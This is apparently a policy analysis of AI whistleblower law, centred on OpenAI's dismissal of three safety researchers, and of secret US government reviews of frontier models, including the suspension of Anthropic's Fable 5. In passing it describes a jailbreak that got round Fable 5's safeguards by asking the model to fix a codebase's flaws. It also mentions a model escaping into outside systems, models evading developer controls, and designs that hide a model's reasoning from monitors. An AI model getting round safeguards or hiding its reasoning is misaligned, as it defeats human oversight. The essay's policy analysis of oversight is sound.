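Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes the researchers, who say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied, "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says she was told she had opened an executive's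 email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she told the executive about her mistake within minutes. All three say nobody explained in writing what information they had mishandled.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in a public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that they had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman later said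 that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that OpenAI had no objection to Wang's access to the inbox in itself, which leaves it unclear what the company did object to in her case.

The public doesn't know what information OpenAI believes the three shared, who received it, or which rule it believes each of them broke. The messages that could settle part of the dispute may no longer exist. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping a personnel matter private, but a company that had fired people for being troublesome would also want to say little. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it wants to get rid of.

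In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman what the three dismissed employees had shared and why this justified dismissing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also wrote that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it replied in August to an earlier letter from Congress.

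If that account is right, some employees had identified the weakness before any outsider knew there was a problem. A deciding body would want warnings like theirs, but the dismissals may have made such warnings less likely. Korbak says former colleagues have become afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, but even employees who don't know who is right can become more cautious because they are unsure which conversations could get them fired.

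### What the existing laws protect

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this does little for AI employees, because the dangers that worry them most may be legal. It cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Newer laws and bills cover some dangers that are not illegal, but they differ in whom they protect and whom those people may tell.

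| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
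| EU whistleblower directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in some cases |
| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and American public bodies |
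| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company who can act |

No row includes an international body, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a safety organisation.

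California's SB 53 covers the narrowest class of employees. Someone who tests whether models can help make weapons probably qualifies. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster and notices an undeclared training run probably doesn't, because managing that sort of risk is not part of the job. That engineer would have to rely on an older California law that protects reports of legal violations. Employees covered by SB 53 have some strong rights. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

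In a lawsuit, that rule could force OpenAI to produce the evidence it has kept private, but the researchers would first have to show they had made a protected report. Their conversations with METR or Greenblatt would not count. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. Concerns they raised inside the company might count if they were about a specific catastrophic danger. A general argument that the industry should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning might be too broad.

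The EU protects many more people. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets its staff send encrypted questions back. The informant needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time. Informants may also go public if the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or if the authorities have failed to act in time. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has not broken the Act, particularly if the model has stayed inside the company, where the Act's reach is disputed.

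New York has an online portal for tips, but Section 740 determines who is protected from retaliation. It is fairly generous because it covers dangers to public health as well as illegal conduct, and it does not limit protection to safety staff. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger.

### The federal bill

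The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill the largest gap by covering any employee or contractor, whatever their job. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourages people from coming forward.

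The bill has supporters in both parties but has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

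The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them have promised to investigate AI companies, and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on frontier developers, to expand incident reporting.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could also weaken California's protections indirectly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that the act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If SB 53 lost its provisions in those areas, California employees would have fewer violations to report. Trahan's November outline would let states keep laws that are more protective. In February the White House helped to stop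 Utah from adding protections when it told the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue. The bill died there.

### An engineer with a warning

A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco tests models for biological risk. An unreleased model, with its safeguards off, gives her help that she believes crosses the danger threshold in her company's published safety framework. Her managers disagree and continue training the model. She wants to tell an international body that is considering a pause.

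An employee who finds that a model has crossed a risk threshold in her company's framework can tell her managers and use the company's anonymous channel. If assessing that risk is her job and the danger could be catastrophic, SB 53 protects her. She can also go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. Crossing a threshold is not illegal, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that ignores the threshold may be breaking the law. If the federal bill had passed, she could also give her evidence to a congressional committee.

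She could report through the AI Office's tool, and the Office might question her employer based on her report. But European protection would probably not help her much, because her employer and contract are American and a court in California would not apply an EU country's employment law to her dismissal. A colleague in the company's Dublin office would be much safer making the same report.

Her protection ends when she contacts the international body. The company could dismiss her for it without breaking any of the laws in the table, and could sue her for violating her confidentiality agreement. She would take this risk even if everything she said was true and the body kept it secret.

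A whistleblower might reach the international body indirectly, by giving her evidence to the Attorney General or a member of Congress and hoping that they passed it on. Members of Congress have unusual freedom to do this because the Constitution protects what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. But the official she told could keep her warning within the government, and the international body would never learn of it.

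### Trade secrets, export controls and classified information

Protection from dismissal also does little for someone who faces prosecution. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not excuse an employee whose disclosure broke another law.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from liability to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures to an officer of an international body, nor does it clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. If an engineer without this immunity were charged with trade-secret theft, she could reasonably argue that she had not meant to benefit anyone economically, but she might have to make that argument in a criminal court.

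Whether export-control law applies depends more on what the whistleblower sends. Giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, even if both people are in California. A short statement that a model failed a named test is unlikely to contain controlled technology, but weights, source code or a detailed explanation of how to make a pathogen might. Serious violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. The rules already contain an exception for certain exports to the IAEA for its safeguards work, so Congress or the Commerce Department could create a similar one for an AI body.

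Classification restricts whistleblowers even more. A private company's test results are not normally classified, since the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. If a government agency tested the same model, its results might be classified even if the company's similar results were not. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception because American law treats them as restricted from the moment someone creates them. Passing on a transcript in which a model worked out part of a nuclear bomb design could therefore be a crime, even if no official had ever seen it. The EU's whistleblower directive does not change national rules on classified information.

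A whistleblower can avoid much of this danger by reporting where the evidence is instead of taking it. The engineer might tell the body only the model's internal name, the date of the test and where the company keeps the log. If the body had a right to inspect, it could then demand the log from the company. She would still have broken her confidentiality agreement, but she would not have taken a dangerous file out of the building.

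### Societal verification and Mordechai Vanunu

Since the 1950s, arms-control thinkers have considered giving such insiders a formal role. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, called one version of the idea societal verification. Under a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, every country would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. A government that wanted to cheat would have to worry about its own scientists, technicians and drivers as well as foreign inspectors.

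The idea depends on how many people know about a violation and how willing each is to report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows decides independently. The chance that at least one speaks is:

| People who know | If each has a 2% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |

A lack of reports can also be informative. Suppose nobody makes false reports and a deciding body puts the chance of a violation at 20%. If a violation had a 98% chance of being reported, the body could lower its estimate to 0.4% after hearing nothing. If that chance were 5%, it could lower its estimate only to 19%. A company could make a report less likely by telling fewer people about a project and publicly punishing anyone who talked. Real employees also influence one another, so one public dismissal might silence many of them at once.

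In some respects, the idea suits AI development better than weapons work. AI staff move between competing companies, and many already discuss risks in public. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang guessed that the nearly 1,400 people who signed the letter on slowing down made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. But signing a letter with more than a thousand others is much safer than giving evidence alone.

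Mordechai Vanunu's experience shows how dangerous it can be to give evidence alone. Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985, took about 60 photographs inside it and gave them to The Sunday Times in London. The newspaper had nuclear scientists question him before it published his account in October 1986. Days before publication, an Israeli agent persuaded him to travel to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release, Israel barred him from leaving the country.

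Vanunu's information was good, and the photographs and expert questioning made it believable. But Israel had not joined the NPT, so the IAEA had no right to inspect Dimona in response. He took his evidence to a newspaper because no international authority was ready to receive it, protect him and act. An employee of an AI developer would have the same problem today, though an American engineer is far more likely to be sued than kidnapped. Someone reporting on a secret military project in China could face much worse.

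### What an international channel would need

An article in the draft superintelligence treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, along with family members at risk. Countries would have to prevent dismissal, prosecution, visa cancellation and other retaliation, and would treat confidentiality agreements as void where they blocked a report. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. The treaty's technical body would run secure channels that accept anonymous reports, and member countries would offer asylum and safe travel documents.

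This is much closer to what the hypothetical engineer needs than anything in current law. But an employee in the United States or China would be reporting to a body that their own government helped run. The channel would need a small intake staff who could hide an informant's identity from all member governments. It might also have to keep citizens of the informant's country away from the case, even if they best understood the evidence.

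Designers of the intake system should assume that the employer can monitor work devices and may ask to see personal phones, as OpenAI did. An encrypted website protects a message in transit, but it can't hide that an employee opened an unusual file an hour before sending the message. Intake staff should therefore tell people early not to collect more documents than they need.

Technical triage, the first sorting of reports by credibility and urgency, requires people who understand frontier models. They would need to ask which checkpoint the employee tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many runs the test included and whether anyone had reproduced the result. Similarly, the scientists who questioned Vanunu could ask questions that an impostor would have struggled to answer.

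The body would need to word its requests so that they did not expose the informant. If only four people knew about a test and the body asked for it by name, the company could narrow the source to those four. The body could instead ask for every biological test from the same three months. Regular random requests would protect the informant even better, because the company could not tell which requests were prompted by a report.

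Asylum would be a last resort, and it would help little if the whistleblower could not travel. In 2013 the United States cancelled the passport of Edward Snowden, who had revealed secret surveillance programmes, and he became stranded in Moscow, where he still lives. A whistleblower who ends up dependent on a rival power is in danger and less believable. Legal immunity at home would be better for almost everyone. The United States could grant it by extending the exception in its trade-secret law to cover disclosures to named officers of the international body, with matching changes to export rules. A government that refused even that limited change would show that it wanted to control which warnings left the country.

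### False reports and legitimate secrets

The prospect of asylum also gives people a reason to invent claims. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials had almost no chance to question him directly, but Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented his claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made them up.

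Mistaken reports would be more common than dishonest ones. An employee might see an alarming result and never hear that a colleague had traced it to a broken test. Wang's estimate implies that frontier companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. If one in 500 sent a mistaken report each year, the body would receive about 30. It could probably check that many, but it could not pause AI development for each one.

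The body should treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to look for other evidence. If the claim is unsupported, the body might request routine records. If a document or a second informant with independent knowledge supports it, the body might demand an inspection. Within hours of receiving any plausible report, the body could ask the company to preserve a checkpoint, since this does little harm if the report is wrong. Stopping one training run for a few days would require more evidence, and a worldwide pause should never depend on an insider's word alone.

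An anonymous report is harder to believe than one from a named person who has put a career at risk, because it might come from a rival company or an intelligence service. Employees also usually have a financial interest in staying silent, since their shares may fall in value if their warnings become public. That makes a named report more persuasive, but few people will make one until they are well protected.

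Whistleblower protection should still allow developers to keep legitimate secrets. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives its designs to a competitor. Leaks can also increase the wider danger from AI, since a published training technique may help every other developer build more capable models.

The OpenAI case shows why safety concerns and trade secrets are sometimes hard to separate. The dismissed researchers worried about designs that would let a model think for longer without writing its reasoning down. Anyone explaining why a particular model has become harder to monitor may have to describe how it works, which is what its developer most wants to hide. Removing the secret details, as Balesni says he did, works for a general proposal but may leave an inspector with too little to investigate.

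A confidential conversation with a vetted expert would protect the company better than a leak to a newspaper, and the body would learn more from it than from a censored document. For that to work, employees must know in advance whom they may talk to, about what, and over which system. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out such rules for outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Written rules would also help the company, because it could then name the rule an employee had broken.

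## Secret government reviews in the United States

An international body that received an employee's warning would want to test the model for itself. The United States government can already do this. Its specialists examine unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed. In June 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models based on evidence it did not publish.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

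On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied in every country, and to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

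Lutnick relied on export-control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both uses were new. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export-control expert who said the department had never used the statutory power before. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department could not yet control it. An Anthropic customer with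 employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The order restricted who could use the models and, on a few hours' notice, took a product away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. It was not a pause, because it did not require Anthropic to stop training, and the company could continue developing the models with American staff.

### What each side disclosed

The government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, which cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not detail the concern, and officials gave the company only verbal evidence. The officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

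Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration that identified a few minor, already public vulnerabilities, and said other available models could find them without a jailbreak. It had also read a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

The two accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak could give a foreign intelligence service the abilities the safeguards were meant to block. The dispute is over how much the jailbreak added to what anyone could already do with other models. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call it trivial, and the government may have known more than it told the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, but they presumably hadn't seen the government's evidence either.

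It is also unclear who in the government assessed the danger. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment happened elsewhere in the department and mentioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

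A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials reversed their decision within three days of the launch. A good reviewer should be willing to do that when new evidence justifies it, but without a published finding, outsiders could not tell whether the reversal was justified.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

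That statement leaves several explanations open. Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak, officials may have found that they had overestimated it, or the shutdown may have become too politically damaging. Another government deciding whether to worry about Anthropic's next model would draw a different conclusion from each.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under similar pressure but without an order. The company showed the government the model's capabilities before release. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers."

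De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restricted release lasted two weeks. She says that roughly 100 organisations had approved access by August, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

A request is quicker than an order and can be better suited to the risk, since defenders get time to repair their systems before everyone has the model. But a request is also harder to challenge. The customer who sued over Fable 5 could point to a signed letter and argue that it exceeded the law. Someone waiting for GPT-5.6 could complain only about OpenAI's decision, and OpenAI was free to delay its own product.

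### CAISI, TRAINS and the June framework

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is part of NIST and does much of the government's testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and CAISI now has agreements with five developers. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that CAISI's teams can examine unreleased models, with safeguards reduced or removed, to judge their capabilities and national security risks.

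Few people at a standards agency know how to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is accurate. The government therefore set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024. It brings together specialists from agencies including the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy. Some of the Energy Department's laboratories design American nuclear weapons. These specialists can recognise a dangerous answer that a private evaluator would miss, but they often can't explain in public why it is dangerous.

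On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, to design a framework for further reviews, in which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. A full review would last about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 described as appropriate in the EU's code. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Participation is voluntary, but a developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products might feel compelled to take part.

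Kessler told Congress that he expected public, industry-wide rules for reviewing frontier models, according to MLex. The White House announced in August that the framework was complete, but kept the text secret. The method for deciding which models the framework covers is classified, so a company may not know during training whether its model will need a review. De Mooy also cites a report that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI had published some before, including a 2025 assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

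Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the non-profit filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy requested the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House held that some of the material was classified and that the rest was still not for general release. "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", a spokesperson said.

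The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, material that another law protects, and internal deliberations or privileged advice. TecnoAndroid had reported that the framework itself was not classified. Perhaps only a few lines are classified, but the government said it could not release even part of any record.

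### What secrecy protects

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A report that explains how a tester got round a model's safeguards lets others do the same until the developer blocks the method. A detailed account of a successful simulated attack can show real attackers which techniques work and which defences the government relies on. Test questions lose their value once developers can train models on them. Reports on safeguards or internal signals can reveal trade secrets, and developers would share less with an agency that published them.

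Most of these reasons apply to the technical content of a finding, not to whether a review took place or how it ended. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the strength of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. A company can tell whether the rules apply to its product without knowing how the government would break the encryption.

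AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks shows that a tester can publish alarming results without publishing a method. An American agency with the same results could also have published them this way. The United States instead kept its findings secret, and it also limited what AISI could find out when the White House asked companies in September to hold new models back from AISI.

It is hard to see what the government protected by staying silent in the Fable case. Anthropic published a general description of the jailbreak within hours of receiving the letter. If that description was complete, the government gained little by withholding its own account. If there was a more serious technique, the government could have said so without describing it.

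### What secrecy costs

Without outside checks, mistakes and improper motives can persist. Relations between Anthropic and the administration broke down months before the Fable order, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cutting it off from federal business. Anthropic sued, and the government had to give the court its reasons.

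Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "the record is slim". The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them, which the government later abandoned. In August the judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic.

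That ruling shows that a security rationale can fail once someone independent reads the file, and no court has reported reading the file on Fable 5. It does not show that the Fable order was also retaliation. The stated danger was different, and a hacking model with weak safeguards is a reasonable concern.

Secrecy also makes an appeal nearly useless. Anthropic could dispute the jailbreak only because officials had described it orally and the company had found a report it thought was the source. If it had guessed wrong, it would have answered the wrong accusation. Its customers had even less information about the accusation.

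Other governments face the same difficulty when asked to act. The Fable order cut off hospitals, banks and public agencies in allied countries, whose governments had no published finding to examine. If the United States proposed a worldwide pause on similar evidence, China would probably suspect a trick to preserve an American lead. Even a friendly government would struggle to explain to its parliament why it was closing data centres over a report it had not read.

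### Ways to disclose part of a finding

A government can release part of what it knows and keep the rest secret. The remedies differ in who learns what, as the Fable case illustrates.

| Remedy | What it might have disclosed in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Redacted reasons | That a jailbreak existed, who had tested it and what it let the model do, without the prompts |
| Cleared reviewers | An independent opinion on whether other public models could do the same |
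| Tiered circulation | The outcome to everyone, test scores to allied governments, the jailbreak to a few specialists |
| Delayed publication | The full technique, once Anthropic had blocked it |
| Directory of non-sensitive results | That the government had tested Fable 5 before release, and perhaps the result |

To defend itself, a developer needs at least a redacted statement of the government's reasons. De Mooy proposes that every restriction come with a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with narrow redactions. The explanation would also tell the developer how to get the restriction lifted, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. Reviews would have a time limit, after which the model could go on sale unless the government invoked a specific legal power. A developer could take advantage of this limit by handing over documents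 late, so the time limit should be paused while reviewers are waiting for the developer's answer.

A redacted document is of little use when the redacted part is the whole argument, but reviewers with security clearance can read that part. British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. They usually can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, which makes it hard to discover an innocent explanation. An AI equivalent would need engineers as well as lawyers, since the dispute over Fable 5 was about what other models could do.

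In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled an EU asset freeze on Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council had put on a terrorism list, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The following year the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Some states have agreed to show the Ombudsperson confidential material. A deciding body could appoint someone similar to read a government's evidence and report whether it supported the proposed pause, but states would still choose whether to share it.

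Tiered circulation would spread knowledge further. The IAEA already limits inspection details to staff who need them and, where necessary, its Board. An AI body might give all its members the name of the model, the kind of danger and the reviewers' confidence, while a small technical group read the transcripts. Every government would then have something to base its vote on. But governments outside the group would have to trust it, and they would do so more readily if its members came from rival states.

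Delayed publication works well for a jailbreak because secrecy matters much less once the developer has fixed the problem. It works less well for a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the method will be as dangerous in six months as it is now. Publication also comes too late to help with the original decision, although officials may be more careful if they know that experts will read their reasoning within a year.

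A Paris text of November 2026 provides for a directory of non-sensitive results. The directory could save governments from repeating each other's tests and show which models nobody had examined. But the sensitive results are likely to be the alarming ones, so a body using the directory to make decisions would see the reassuring results without the warnings, as when a developer shares only the tests that found no problems. The directory would be much more useful if it listed every test, with the date, the tester and the word "withheld" where necessary, so that the body would know what to ask for.

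De Mooy's proposal for yearly statistics would serve a similar purpose without revealing any techniques. Figures for the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcomes would show whether the government ever restricts a model and whether it treats some companies more harshly than others.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The June order left open who should be able to stop a model and what they should have to prove. On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that addressed both questions. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have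 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

The rival FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the Commerce Department act alone. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) says the department could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

| | June 2026 export order | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
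|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce |
| What the government must show | An unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reach | Use by foreign nationals | Development, release and internal use | Development, release and internal use |

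Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, called the draft's standard "absurdly high". *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his comments. Calvin says Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to that explanation. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin adds that the draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws or court orders to suspend a model. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for such an order.

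Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thought limiting emergency powers might make sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. The events of February and June gave Anthropic good reason for that distrust. Based on the evidence described publicly, the government would probably not have met the draft's standard in the case of Fable 5.

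Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a post, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He presented the draft bill as a basis for discussion and said the company would keep discussing the burden of proof. He also pointed out that a court could halt a model used only inside a company, and that developers would have to report a model that broke out and entered outside systems. The Hugging Face attack would therefore have required a report, but it probably would not have justified a halt.

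Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. This seems to conflict with CNA's report that the draft would forbid any other department or official to suspend a model. If he is right, Commerce could avoid the court by sending another letter like the one in June, and the strict standard would protect developers least in the situation that made them want it.

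### Proving a danger with the other side's evidence

Almost everything Commerce would have to prove depends on facts the developer holds. Whether a risk is imminent may depend on the training schedule and how the company plans to use the model. Whether a milder measure would work depends on how well the company's safeguards perform. The judge would also have to weigh the company's losses against the danger, and the company has the best figures for those losses.

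The draft addresses this through independent evaluators, who would have to tell Commerce about any imminent risk they found within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The present contracts with embedded evaluators contain no such duty. But the developer could choose and pay the evaluator, and Bullock notes that the draft does not require evaluators to have a government licence. An evaluator could also see the danger early and not have to report it until it finished its assessment weeks later.

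The tests from the earlier example of selective disclosure can show how much this matters. A model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and each test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose a judge will halt a model only if the chance of danger is at least 75%. One flag is not enough:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

A second, independent flag would raise the figure to 90%, but the government needs the developer's permission to run another test. If the developer refuses and the judge ignores the refusal, the figure stays at 60% and the case fails. The more dangerous the developer thinks its model is, the more it gains by refusing.

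Courts have a way to deal with this. When one side withholds evidence that it controls, a judge can sometimes assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. With the refusal rates from the example of the hidden data centre (90% for the guilty, 40% for the innocent), counting the refusal as evidence gives:

(0.12 × 0.9) / (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.4) = 0.108 / 0.14 = 77%

That is just enough for a halt, but it is less reliable than the test, because about a quarter of developers in this position would have a safe model. A judge would do better to order the test and halt the model only if the developer disobeyed.

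Thezvi argues that with frontier AI, the government should stop the model first and the parties should argue afterwards, because some mistakes would be irreversible. American workplace-safety law allows a version of this, in which a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. A wrong order does less harm if it lasts days and the developer can challenge it quickly. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Anthropic never got a hearing on the evidence.

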